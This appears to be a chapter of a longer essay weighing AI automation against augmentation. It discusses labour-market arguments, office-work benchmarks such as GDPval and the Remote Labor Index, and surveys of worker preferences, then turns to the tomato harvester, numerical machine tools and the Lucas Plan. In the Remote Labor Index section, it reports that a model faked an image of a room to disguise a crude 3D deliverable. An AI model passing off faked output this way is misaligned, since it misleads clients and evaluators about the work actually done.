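Barnett and colleagues think it cannot. They point out that someone with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without anyone there. In the customer-service example, that reasoning would hold once AI alone left fewer than about 13 percent of contacts unresolved, because it would then beat the person with AI even with the customer's losses included.

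So the third premise holds for any job where a person no longer improves the result enough to justify the extra cost. Barnett and colleagues expect that to happen in virtually every job, but their main argument is that a machine could in principle do any task. Some customers may also value dealing with a person in itself, as Klarna's chief executive came to believe.

Drago thinks augmentation could stay competitive for a long time. It has more potential buyers because there are more workers than employers. More buyers would also give its makers faster feedback. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so their choice of project matters too. He admits he cannot guarantee any of this. His case also relied on AI agents being clumsy in 2025, and that part has weakened as agents have improved.

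The last premise is that anyone who abstains will fall behind. Competition among AI companies supports it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. But abstaining is the extreme case, and a country could adopt AI widely while still taxing the replacement of workers or requiring a human in certain jobs. If every company selling in a market must follow the same rule, none loses ground to local rivals by obeying it. Exporters would still face foreign competitors not bound by the rule, so the premise is strongest for goods and software that cross borders easily and weakest for services such as nursing.

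### Pace, form and owners

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that someone will eventually build machines that can replace most workers, not when. Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation can cause delay, and they end their essay by recruiting engineers to speed up development, which would be pointless if timing did not matter. A ten-year delay would give a 55-year-old worker time to reach retirement. Drago notes that Google chose to publish the research behind today's language models and that OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT, and he believes such choices brought advanced AI decades closer.

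The form AI will take is also undecided. Drago would like to see powerful tools for narrow problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AI that each person controls and trains on their own knowledge. It is uncertain whether such systems can match general-purpose agents, but the histories of the tomato harvester and the automatic machine tool suggest that engineers have often had more than one workable design.

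Ownership is the easiest of the three to separate from invention, as one of Mechanize's own examples shows. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a telephone patent on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. The telephone would have been invented without Bell, but he got the patent. Similarly, OpenAI's decision to drop its profit cap changed who would gain from its models without changing the models.

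### The case for automation

Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation would be good. They expect it to produce great material wealth and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. Altman expects cheap, widely available AI to speed up scientific discovery and raise living standards for everyone. Automation can also remove harmful work, such as the repetitive picking in Amazon's warehouses.

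Lower prices could make up for a large loss of pay. If a household earns and spends $50,000 a year, and automation cuts all prices by 60 percent while the household's pay falls by half, its remaining $25,000 buys what $62,500 used to buy, so it is a quarter better off. A household whose pay falls to zero benefits from lower prices only if it has savings, owns shares or receives money from the government.

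In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below what a person needs to survive in the next 20 years, and a two in three chance in the next 100. He wrote that average wages rose alongside past automation, but that it replaced people only in certain tasks, whereas AGI could also do whatever new tasks the economy created. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, charity and government payments. Rich countries already tax and redistribute on a huge scale, even though their wealthiest citizens would presumably prefer less of it.

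Drago doubts this would last. He compares a fully automated economy to states that live on oil revenue, where rulers need little work from their citizens and often invest little in them. Mechanize has cited Qatar as an oil and gas state that shares its wealth. Norway is a more encouraging example, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and it pays the proceeds into a public fund. Its experience suggests that people should secure a claim on the income from automation early, while employers still need their work and would lose money in a strike.

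## Tests that score AI against people and tests that score people using AI

OpenAI needs tests to judge how close its models are to the goal in its charter, outperforming people at most valuable work. Developers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark becomes a target once engineers keep the changes that raise the score and the company publishes the result next to its rivals' at launch.

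*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares AI models with people on office work, describes a small case at OpenAI of a test score guiding improvements. GPT-5 often lost to people because of bad formatting, so the researchers wrote instructions telling it to check its files before handing them in. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The researchers suggested that training could bring similar gains. Customers also dislike broken slides, so in this case working to raise the score improved the product, but engineers have less reason to improve anything the benchmark doesn't measure.

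### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval is named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 well-paid, mainly computer-based occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Patwardhan told Axios that the test was a key way to measure progress towards AGI.

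For 220 of the tasks, another professional from the same occupation sees the request and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and one by a model, and decides which is better. The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so a tie counts as a success for the AI. Judging is partly a matter of taste, and two experts agreed only 71 percent of the time.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested in 2025, winning or tying 47.6 percent of comparisons. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5. In September the company left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* still ranks new models on the tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 first in November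 2026. The benchmark compares models only with one another, so its scores don't show how often a model matches a professional.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that people had already finished, mostly freelancers on the job site Upwork. An agent gets the original brief and files. Evaluators compare its work with the original and decide whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

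| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| What counts as success | An expert rates the AI's work as good or better | It is as good, and a client would accept it |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The same model comes close to beating professionals on one test and fails almost completely on the other. Much of the gap is probably due to the kind of work, since models are weaker at video and 3D design than at writing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a floor-plan project in which GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model with an attractive picture of the room, which it had faked with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the problem. The Center also tried an AI judge, which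 put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 percent, almost three times the human evaluators' figure.

The top automation rate has still risen fast, from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. Some of the increase came from giving the agents more resources. They now get up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticises drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the usual $50. Newer models, such as November's Fable 5.2, would probably score higher.

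Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing all the projects if the buyer picks the cheapest acceptable option for each. Suppose freelancers charge $200 for one project and $1,000 for another, and an AI can do only the first, for $20. The total falls from $1,200 to $1,020, so autoflation is 15 percent. Like the narrow count in the customer-service example, the formula includes the freelancer's pay as a cost to save but leaves out what the freelancer loses.

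Both tests also exclude work that depends on dealing with other people. GDPval omits tasks that require communication between colleagues, and the Remote Labor Index omits customer service and tutoring. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that models receive a complete brief, whereas workers often have to find out what the client wants. They conclude that even very high scores would not mean AI could take over whole jobs. People would spend more time delegating work and checking it.

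That could still mean far fewer paid hours. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a routine in which an expert tries the model first and does the task themselves if the result is unsatisfactory. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, checking the model's work takes one, and the model gets one try. If 47.6 percent of its attempts are good enough, the expert spends an average of 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours. At 84.9 percent, the average is about 2.1 hours. An expert still approves every piece of work, but at that higher rate the firm needs about 70 percent fewer expert hours than it would without AI.

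### The charge of imitation

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu and five co-authors argued that the AI field rewards imitating people over improving what people can do. They see intelligence as social, since people achieve most of what they do by working with others, and so consider a machine that performs well alone a poor goal.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) applies this criticism to benchmarks. Researchers conventionally call a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline. Most benchmarks reward confident answers, so a model gains little by asking what the user meant or admitting it is unsure. Few reward a model for teaching the user anything.

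Their best evidence is a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, who found that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, because people struggle to predict when a complex model will be wrong. In an invented example, one model gets 90 of 100 cases right, but its ten mistakes look like its correct answers, and the person checking them catches two. Another model gets 85 right, but its mistakes fall in cases it has marked as doubtful, and the person catches 12 of the 15. The second team ends with 97 correct answers and the first with 92, although a benchmark that tested the models alone would rank the first model higher.

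It is less clear that benchmarks push companies towards replacing workers. OpenAI published its charter seven years before GDPval, so in that case the goal came before the test. Employers also have their own reasons to want fewer paid hours. A different benchmark might change which features engineers improve without changing what companies want to buy.

### Scoring the team

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", named after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth, in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Whoever designs one has to decide who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* puts the score in the form economists use for a factory's output:

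Y = f(K, L)

Y is how well the team does, K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes the person spends. The evaluators also measure the person without AI, f(0, L), and the AI without a person, f(K, 0). Suppose accountants alone score 60 out of 100, the AI alone scores 80 and the two together score 88. The AI adds 28 points to the accountants' score, and the accountants add 8 to the AI's. A developer that wanted to raise the combined score would have a reason to make its model easier to question and correct.

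An employer could instead use the same figures to ask whether 8 points are worth an accountant's salary. If the next model scores 87 alone and the team still scores 88, the accountant adds only one point. The Lab also recommends reporting how much the score changes with each extra minute of human time, which a manager would want to know before cutting those minutes. Centaur evaluations can encourage augmentation, but they can't guarantee that employers will choose it.

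Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real bugs in open-source software. Some participants would work alone, some with an AI in real time, and some by handing work to an AI and checking it later. The AI would try to fix the same bugs by itself. Evaluators would record how many bugs were fixed and how long it took, and check whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones. They would also test participants without AI before and after, to see whether the participants had learned anything.

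Results depend heavily on the participants. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark with human-only, AI-only and joint settings, reports that 12 of its 15 best performers said they had relied on the AI for strategy, and their session records fit that account. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Chan on creative work, in which non-experts came closer to expert quality when they used a language model as a sounding board. Experts did worse when the model wrote the first draft, because they stuck too closely to it. A company that supplied its own participants could therefore raise its score by recruiting better ones. Evaluators can reduce the problem by having the same people work with and without AI, or by assigning people to models at random.

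Cost is a bigger obstacle. GDPval is already expensive, because graders made nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks per model, almost 2,000 in all, averaging over an hour each. But its professionals had to do the tasks only once, and OpenAI can compare every new model with their work. In a centaur evaluation, people have to repeat the tasks with each new model, preferably people who haven't seen the answers. With three people per task, at up to seven hours each, that would add up to 4,620 hours per model before grading. Simulated users would be cheaper, but Kulveit and colleagues accept that they probably understate fatigue, bias and the variety of real people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab was still preparing its own centaur evaluations when it described the method.

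Solo tests also remain necessary for safety. A self-driving car has to brake in time even if its passenger isn't watching, and an AI agent that works unsupervised for hours has to behave well with nobody there to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues agree, and propose solo tests for routine screening, simulated partners for quick experiments, and tests with real people before a company releases a system. For some dangers, though, evaluators should test a person and a model together. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they need to know what a person can do with it that the person couldn't do alone.

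Tests of AI working alone can also help workers. Mazeika and colleagues built their index partly to help policymakers and the public anticipate automation. If developers published only scores for people working with AI, a freelance animator would find it harder to tell how soon clients might manage without her.

### What workers want automated

Neither kind of test shows which tasks AI should take over. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao of Stanford University and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations. In recorded interviews and questionnaires, the workers rated how much they wanted an AI agent to do tasks from their own jobs. The ratings covered 844 tasks. Separately, 52 AI experts judged what the technology could do.

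Workers and experts also used a five-level scale of human involvement, the Human Agency Scale. At level 1 the AI does the whole task alone, and at level 2 it needs a little human input at key points. Level 3 is an equal partnership. At level 4 the AI needs substantial human input to succeed, and at level 5 it can't work without a person's continuous involvement. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership.

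Workers favoured automating about 46 percent of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. Shao and colleagues then matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products address. About 41 percent of the matches were to tasks that workers did not much want automated. Workers were unenthusiastic about more than half of all tasks, so start-ups choosing at random would also have picked many of these. The figure therefore suggests that investors and founders pay little attention to workers' wishes, not that they deliberately go against them. It also counts matches between companies and tasks, so it doesn't show where most of the money went.

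For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Ranjit, Swayamdipta and Zhou (2026) surveyed workers and developers about 171 tasks, then used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks that people do with computers. Tasks that gave workers happiness or a sense of control appeared to be disproportionately exposed to AI. Developers said they emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination in their systems, while workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical. People rated fewer than 2 percent of the tasks directly, so the wider pattern depends on how accurately the models rated the rest.

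Many people want both automation and augmentation. Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. When asked what they hoped an AI economy would look like in ten years, over half described working with AI in jobs that still felt meaningful, and just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts. Those who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security, but they may have been enthusiasts to begin with. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers, and only 12 percent were women.

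### How people use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude's use, also tracks how much people delegate. An AI classifier labels a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little input, or mainly sends back requests for changes. More collaborative conversations count as augmentation.

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business use through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, was automation. On the Claude.ai website the share was about half. Augmentation then became slightly more common than automation there, with Kulveit and colleagues citing a rise from 47 to 52 percent. In data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found a further slight increase in augmentation on both the website and the API.

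This small trend towards augmentation may not mean that people are delegating less. Anthropic's survey report from June describes fast growth in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude program and do other work for long stretches. People gave Claude more freedom there than in chat, even for the same kind of output. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session took a single request. If people move their most automated work from chat to such tools, the remaining chats will look more collaborative. For example, if 100 chats were split evenly between automation and augmentation, moving ten automated ones elsewhere would raise the augmentation share to 56 percent without anyone working more closely with Claude.

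The categories are also rough. The classifier can label a conversation as automation even if the person sends back ten corrections that may contribute a great deal to the result. A recipe request and a week's work on a business plan each count as one conversation. Around 35 percent of weekday conversations, and nearly half of weekend ones, are for personal use and may involve no paid work.

Even a perfectly accurate label would describe only the conversation. A user who has Claude translate a contract may be a translator getting through more work, a shopkeeper who would never have paid for a translation, or a manager who has just stopped hiring translators. The transcript could look the same in all three cases, and only the manager's payroll would show that someone had lost work.

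## The tomato harvester and the automatic machine tool

People disagreed about whether machines should help workers or replace them long before language models existed. Two well-documented disputes concern American machines developed after the Second World War: a tomato harvester from the University of California, and machine tools that cut metal automatically. Public money helped pay for both, which gave critics a reason to ask whose interests the machines served.

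### Breeding a tomato for a machine

In 1949 Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the university's Davis campus, and Coby Lorenzen, an engineer, set out to mechanise the harvest of tomatoes for ketchup, sauce and paste. Workers picked these tomatoes by hand into 50-pound boxes, returning to each field several times as the fruit ripened. The machine would cross the field once, cut off whole plants, shake the tomatoes loose and carry them on conveyor belts past workers who rode along and threw out the bad ones.

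The tomatoes of the time burst or would not come off the vine, and colleagues treated the project as a joke for nearly a decade, according to de la Peña (2013). Each year Hanna bred new varieties while Lorenzen rebuilt the machine. Hanna learned to "look at a plant mechanically", putting flavour and appearance second to whether the fruit survived the harvester. In 1959 they finally had a thick-skinned, oval tomato called VF-145 and a machine that could pick it.

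Canneries and the government had to change too. Canneries began taking tomatoes in 12.5-ton truckloads, according to Philip Martin, an economist writing for the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), a think tank that favours less immigration. At recent prices, a grower loses about $2 if a cannery rejects a box and $1,000 if it rejects a truckload, so growers might have disputed every rejection. Government-run stations prevented this by testing random samples.

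Congress also made pickers harder to find by ending the bracero programme in 1964. Most pickers had been braceros, Mexican guest workers admitted under that programme. NBER's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017) summarises a study by three economists who found that farms responded by adopting labour-saving technology rather than raising wages or hiring more domestic workers. According to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), a history by a museum curator, machines harvested 20 percent of California's processing tomatoes in 1965, 70 percent in 1966 and 99.9 percent by 1970.

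### Farms, jobs and prices

The number of tomato farmers had fallen by 82 percent by 1971. A harvester cost between $50,000 and $200,000, which hurt small growers. If a $50,000 machine lasts five years and saves $6 a ton, a grower needs to harvest about 1,670 tons a year to break even, ignoring interest. At 20 tons an acre, that takes 83 acres. Martin describes an industry that went from thousands of farmers with a few acres each to hundreds of farmers with hundreds of acres each.

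Farm workers who later sued the university estimated that 18,000 jobs were lost, while *From Ketchup to California Cuisine* (Carlisle-Cummins, 2015) gives 32,000. Neither figure separates the effect of the machine from that of the end of the bracero programme. The guest workers would have lost their jobs anyway when the programme ended, but without the harvester, local workers would have had the chance to fill those jobs, perhaps at higher pay.

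Brandt and French (1981), in *An Analysis of Economic Relationships and Projected Adjustments*, tried to isolate the harvester's effect by using a statistical model of the industry to compare what happened with a scenario in which people kept picking by hand. They estimated that by 1977 the harvester had displaced nearly 20 million hours of seasonal work, equal to about 40,000 ten-week jobs. Cheaper tomatoes raised output and created work in canneries and on the machines, which made up for much of the loss. Total employment was still lower with the harvester than without it under every assumption they tried about labour costs. Yet the industry employed more people after mechanisation than before, because demand had grown so much.

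The economists' defence draws its figures from the same model. Consumer prices were 5 to 15 percent lower than they would have been with hand-picking, and the remaining jobs tended to pay better and require less physical effort. In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, Schmitz and Seckler (1970) estimated a gross social return of around 1,000 percent on research and development spending. They found that the return would have remained very favourable even if someone had compensated the pickers for their lost wages, but nobody did because the pickers had no union to demand it.

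A common test in economics counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. In Kasy's notation, the test gives everyone's dollar the same weight. A few cents saved on each bottle of ketchup, across millions of households, can easily exceed the wages that pickers lose. That is an equally good argument for building the harvester and for taxing some of the gain to compensate the pickers.

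The electronic sorter, which came next, was harder to defend than the harvester. It used light sensors to tell green tomatoes from ripe ones, which was the job of the people riding on the harvester. *No Hands Touch the Land*, an article in the activist magazine *Science for the People*, reported that sorters replaced 5,000 workers in 1976 and that 250 unemployed workers picketed the Davis campus that August. Brandt and French projected that full adoption would displace 4.4 to 5.4 million hours of work a year, with only a modest effect on the price growers received, and would create far less cannery work than the work it displaced.

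### Winner's argument about intention

In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner used the harvester to argue that a design can favour some people over others without anyone intending it. In his account, university research, new machines and the profits of large growers had reinforced one another for years, so each new project tended to suit the farms that were already big. He contrasted this with the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built to keep out buses and the poorer people who rode them, though later scholars have disputed that story.

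That fits what is known of the inventors, Hanna and Lorenzen. They were absorbed in a problem that most of their colleagues thought impossible to solve, and they worried about losing the crop if the braceros left. The machine had a break-even point of 83 acres whether or not they thought about it.

But almost any expensive machine favours people who can afford it, so unequal results alone are weak grounds for complaint. Winner's argument is more useful as a reason to ask what else the university could have done with its staff and money. William Hoerger, a lawyer for the farm workers, said small farmers needed help with management, finance and marketing, not techniques that required large investments.

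Some farm equipment also helps pickers without replacing them. Martin describes conveyor belts that travel ahead of strawberry pickers so that they walk less, and platforms that let apple pickers work without ladders. But strawberry growers who provided the belts wanted to pay less per box, and disputes with workers over the gains slowed the belts' spread in northern California.

### The lawsuit against the university

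In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, a group that supported small farms and the rural poor, and 19 farm workers sued the university. Their broadest claims failed before trial, including allegations that some of the university's governors had financial interests in companies that gained from the research, and that using public funds to help private producers was an illegal gift. The one claim that survived was based on the Hatch Act of 1887, under which the federal government helps pay for agricultural research at state universities.

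The Hatch Act's purposes include efficient production, a "sound and prosperous agriculture and rural life", and the welfare of consumers. The plaintiffs argued that public research money had to serve the people Congress meant to help, and that the university had no way of checking whether it did. In November 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh agreed. He interpreted the Act and later laws as requiring the university to give small family farmers "primary consideration", and as favouring research that helped consumers and maintained employment. The Los Angeles Times article *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* reported that he gave the university 90 days to plan changes to its $116-million-a-year programme and wanted annual progress reports for five years.

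The university's lawyers said this threatened academic freedom, because scientists should choose projects on scientific merit. In its editorial *Setback for Research*, the Los Angeles Times sympathised with the plaintiffs but feared the ruling would do more harm than good.

A state appeals court reversed the ruling in May 1989. In *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*, Low (1989) began with the wording of the Hatch Act, which never mentions the small family farmer. The court said that where a law does not address a question, judges should accept a reasonable reading by the agency in charge. The Department of Agriculture had approved the university's way of choosing projects and did not require the university to study who would gain or lose. Congress had also passed a separate law to fund research for small farms, which suggested that it had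 not meant to narrow the Hatch Act. A 1977 law declared that farm programmes should not put family farms at an unfair disadvantage, but it only required the department to report to Congress.

Low wrote that "the judiciary is not the forum to debate national farm policy" and noted that the trial court had never found that Hatch Act money paid for research that harmed anyone. The court ruled that a list of broad public purposes gave farm workers no right to make the university weigh their interests. It did not decide whether the harvester was good for California. Anthropic's duty to balance the interests of the people it affects is similarly vague and also gives them no right to sue.

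Even a win might have changed less than the plaintiffs hoped, since federal money made up only 3 percent of the research station's budget. The campaign had more success outside court. Carlisle-Cummins credits it with pushing the university to open a Small Farm Center in 1979 and with a 1985 state bill that funded research on sustainable farming. Martin writes that lawsuits and a growing supply of farm workers caused research on labour-saving machines to shrink in the 1970s, but this suit came too late in the decade to explain much of that decline.

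### Record-playback and numerical control

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. In the 1940s a skilled machinist guided the cutting with cranks and levers while watching and listening. Factories usually made these parts in small batches, so an automatic machine had to switch easily from one shape to another. It needed instructions that someone could store and replace.

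General Electric, the machine-tool company Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed the first workable method of automating machine tools, called record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back made the machine repeat them. If a customer ordered 50 parts that each took an hour, the machinist would cut the first and the tape would run the machine for the other 49. Record-playback would also have reduced the hours of skilled work, but a machinist would still have decided how to cut each new part.

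Numerical control moved that decision to an office. Programmers described the part mathematically, worked out the cutting tool's path and turned it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on a tape. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine three years later.

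The historian David Noble argued that numerical control won for social as well as technical reasons. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) traces at least $62 million of military spending on the technology between 1949 and 1959. At first only one machine-tool builder was willing to invest its own money. Then the Air Force agreed to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories, and to pay the contractors to learn to use them. Other builders quickly joined in. They competed to meet the Air Force's specifications and had little reason to make a cheap machine for a small workshop.

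The Air Force also promoted a programming language called APT, which could direct a tool along five axes of movement. APT needed large computers and programmers trained in mathematics. Aircraft companies could pass these costs on to the government, but most metalworking firms were small and could not. Noble says that making APT the standard held back simpler languages for a decade.

Noble's other explanation is that managers wanted control of the shop floor. Machinists often held back their pace, partly because managers might cut the pay per piece if they worked too fast. A potential customer who saw record-playback reportedly asked for a machine that would do "what we say, not what we do". An engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control put the process "firmly in the hands of management". In a later interview with Multinational Monitor (1984), Noble cited a study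 in which direct labour made up about 10 percent of metalworking costs, but 80 percent of engineering effort went into reducing it.

### How much of Noble's case survives

Noble himself conceded the main technical objection. The Air Force wanted complex aircraft parts that required a tool to move along four or five axes. Machinists could not cut these parts by hand, so they could not record them for playback either. Management's wish for power is not needed to explain the choice of numerical control for those parts.

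The subsidy explains much of the use of numerical control for the many simpler parts that a machinist could have recorded, and a British comparison supports this. Hamilton (1997) found that four British projects to develop automatic controls for machine tools began in the mid-1950s, but the expected market failed to appear and the companies abandoned all the early ones. This suggests that numerical control was not an obvious bargain for ordinary customers. Britain and the United States differed in other ways, however, so the comparison cannot settle how much the Air Force's orders contributed.

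The evidence that managers wanted control is also strong, but it is harder to show that this decided the outcome. Numerical control promised savings on labour and on the templates and holding devices that factories had to make and store. Noble warned that firms seldom checked afterwards whether a machine had paid for itself, so it is hard to prove that they bought it for either profit or power. His 1984 book, *Forces of Production*, divided historians. According to *David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial in the journal *Technology and Culture*, David Brody accused him of dogmatism, while Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought he had neglected chronology and economic explanations.

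The weakest part of the argument is any suggestion that numerical control must strip machinists of their skill. B. Kuttner, who ran a toolmaking company, wrote to The New York Review of Books in 1984 that he had never seen numerical control work without an experienced machinist in charge. In small workshops the same person planned the cuts and ran the machine, which he called the opposite of deskilling. Kuttner believed such workshops had about 90 percent of the machines. The reviewer James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of the machines. Kuttner seems to have been wrong about the share, but his account of his own trade shows that the technology could leave machinists in control.

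Noble's own examples also show deployers deciding how much operators could do with machines that allowed them to do more. Two managers in Connecticut told him that machine operators could not write programs. When he pointed out that operators already read the coded tapes, one admitted that management did not want them to write programs. At another company, operators worked without foremen, scheduled their own jobs and received some training in programming. Morale improved and they spoiled fewer parts, but managers ended the experiment, complaining that the union wanted to extend it.

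### The limits of the analogy with AI

Noble's account of the Air Force applies fairly well to AI. Developers respond to large buyers, and an employer who wants fewer paid hours can usually spend more than an employee who wants help with tedious work. Record-playback also shows that a rejected design may have been usable for much of the market, which is evidence against the claim that technology can develop in only one way.

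Early choices in AI can become hard to reverse, as they did with APT and the harvester. Once California's canneries had rebuilt their equipment for truckloads, a grower who wanted to go back to hand-picking would have had trouble selling the crop. A company that reorganises its work around AI agents may lose the staff who knew how to do that work. But software is easier to change than a cannery. Facebook could set the weight of an angry reaction to zero without replacing any equipment, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again within a few years.

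AI is also much more general. A tomato harvester can only harvest tomatoes, so its designers largely determined how it would affect pickers. The same language model can help a translator or replace one, so the deployer makes more of that decision. Record-playback protected machinists because they had to make a new recording for each new part. A model trained on examples of skilled work can attempt tasks that nobody recorded, which removes that protection.

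Private companies pay for most AI development, so critics usually cannot argue that a law like the Hatch Act entitles the public to a say. The sums are also much larger. The Air Force's $62 million would be less than $1 billion in today's money, under a hundredth of what Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales. A government that wanted to influence AI design through funding, as the Air Force did with machine tools, would need to spend far more or choose a narrower part of the market.

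AI may differ from these machines most in how fast it spreads. Manufacturers had to build more than a thousand harvesters, and growers had to find flatter land and learn to grow a new tomato. ChatGPT reached 500 million weekly users within two and a half years of its release, mostly on computers and phones that people already owned. Replacing a job takes longer than opening an account, but even the harvester spread faster than the courts acted. Machines had been harvesting almost all of California's processing tomatoes for nine years when the farm workers sued, and the case took another ten.

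## Worker participation in design, from the Lucas Plan to German works councils

In the 1970s, workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft systems and equipment, proposed what their company should design and make. They were trying to intervene at a much earlier stage than California's farm workers did.

### The Lucas Plan

Lucas Aerospace laid off about 5,000 people between 1970 and 1975. About half of its output was military (McLoughlin, 2017, *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*), so jobs could disappear when a government cancelled an aircraft. Shop stewards, the union representatives workers elect in each factory, formed a joint committee, known as the combine, across the company's 13 sites. In November 1974 about 33 of its members met Tony Benn, the industry secretary in the new Labour government. Benn wrote in his diary that they were "a complete shadow administration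 of a very important kind", and encouraged them to draw up a plan.

The combine wrote to about 180 outside experts and institutions to ask what a workforce with its skills and machines could make. Hardly any sent back ideas, so the stewards turned to their own members. They sent each site a questionnaire about its equipment and skills, and asked people what their factory should be making. The answers yielded ideas for about 150 products, and the combine launched its plan in January 1976. The plan's two aims were to protect members' right to work and to include products useful to the community (Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee, 1976).

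The list included kidney machines, heat pumps, wind turbines and a vehicle that could run on both roads and rails. A hybrid engine design used a small motor running at a steady, efficient speed to charge a battery, which supplied extra power when the driver accelerated. The combine also proposed remotely operated arms for dangerous work such as undersea jobs. A skilled person would steer the arms from a safe place, so the machine would augment the worker, where engineers might otherwise have tried to build a robot that worked alone.

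Management replied that it would stay in aircraft systems, the business it knew. It also refused to negotiate over the plan with the combine, which it did not recognise as a bargaining body. Management had some reason to stay with the business it knew. The stewards could show that their members could make a heat pump, but it was much harder to show that enough customers would pay for one, and many likely buyers were hospitals and local councils with little money.

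The combine argued that the company's accounts left out the cost of unemployment. Suppose a heat-pump factory would lose £1,000 a year for each worker it kept, while each dismissed worker would cost the state £2,000 a year in benefits and lost taxes. Closing the factory would save the company money but leave the company and the state together £1,000 a year worse off per worker. If the government instead paid the company £1,500 a year per worker to stay open, each would be £500 better off per worker than under closure. The plan therefore depended on the government's support almost as much as the employer's.

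Benn had lost his post as industry secretary by the time the combine launched the plan, and ministers referred the stewards to the national confederation of engineering unions. Union leaders objected that committees like the combine bypassed official channels, according to *The Lucas Plan*, an introduction on a website about workers' control. McLoughlin found in declassified files that ministers also feared for the defence industry, which they valued for its jobs, exports and part in the Cold War.

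Lucas never adopted the plan. Many of the combine's members later set up a centre for alternative technology, according to MayDay Rooms, which archives their papers. They worked with academics to build a few prototypes, including the road-rail vehicle. Lucas dismissed Mike Cooley, one of the combine's leaders, in 1981. The Greater London Council then hired him and opened workshops where residents could develop products with engineers. Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the council in 1986.

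Several of the ideas have since become large industries. Toyota began selling its Prius hybrid car in 1997, and wind turbines and heat pumps are now common. That suggests the workers had good judgment about what would be useful. It is weaker evidence that Lucas made a mistake, since a company that started on hybrid engines in 1976 would have waited about 20 years for a mass market. Other engineers were also working on most of these technologies, so the products would probably have been developed without Lucas, but the workers who proposed them depended on the company for their jobs.

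### The Norwegian metalworkers and UTOPIA

Scandinavian unions started from a stronger position. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design to projects that unions and researchers ran together in the 1970s, when computers were starting to take over skilled as well as routine work. In participatory design, the people who will use a system help to design it. They teach the designers how the work is done and learn from them what the technology could do.

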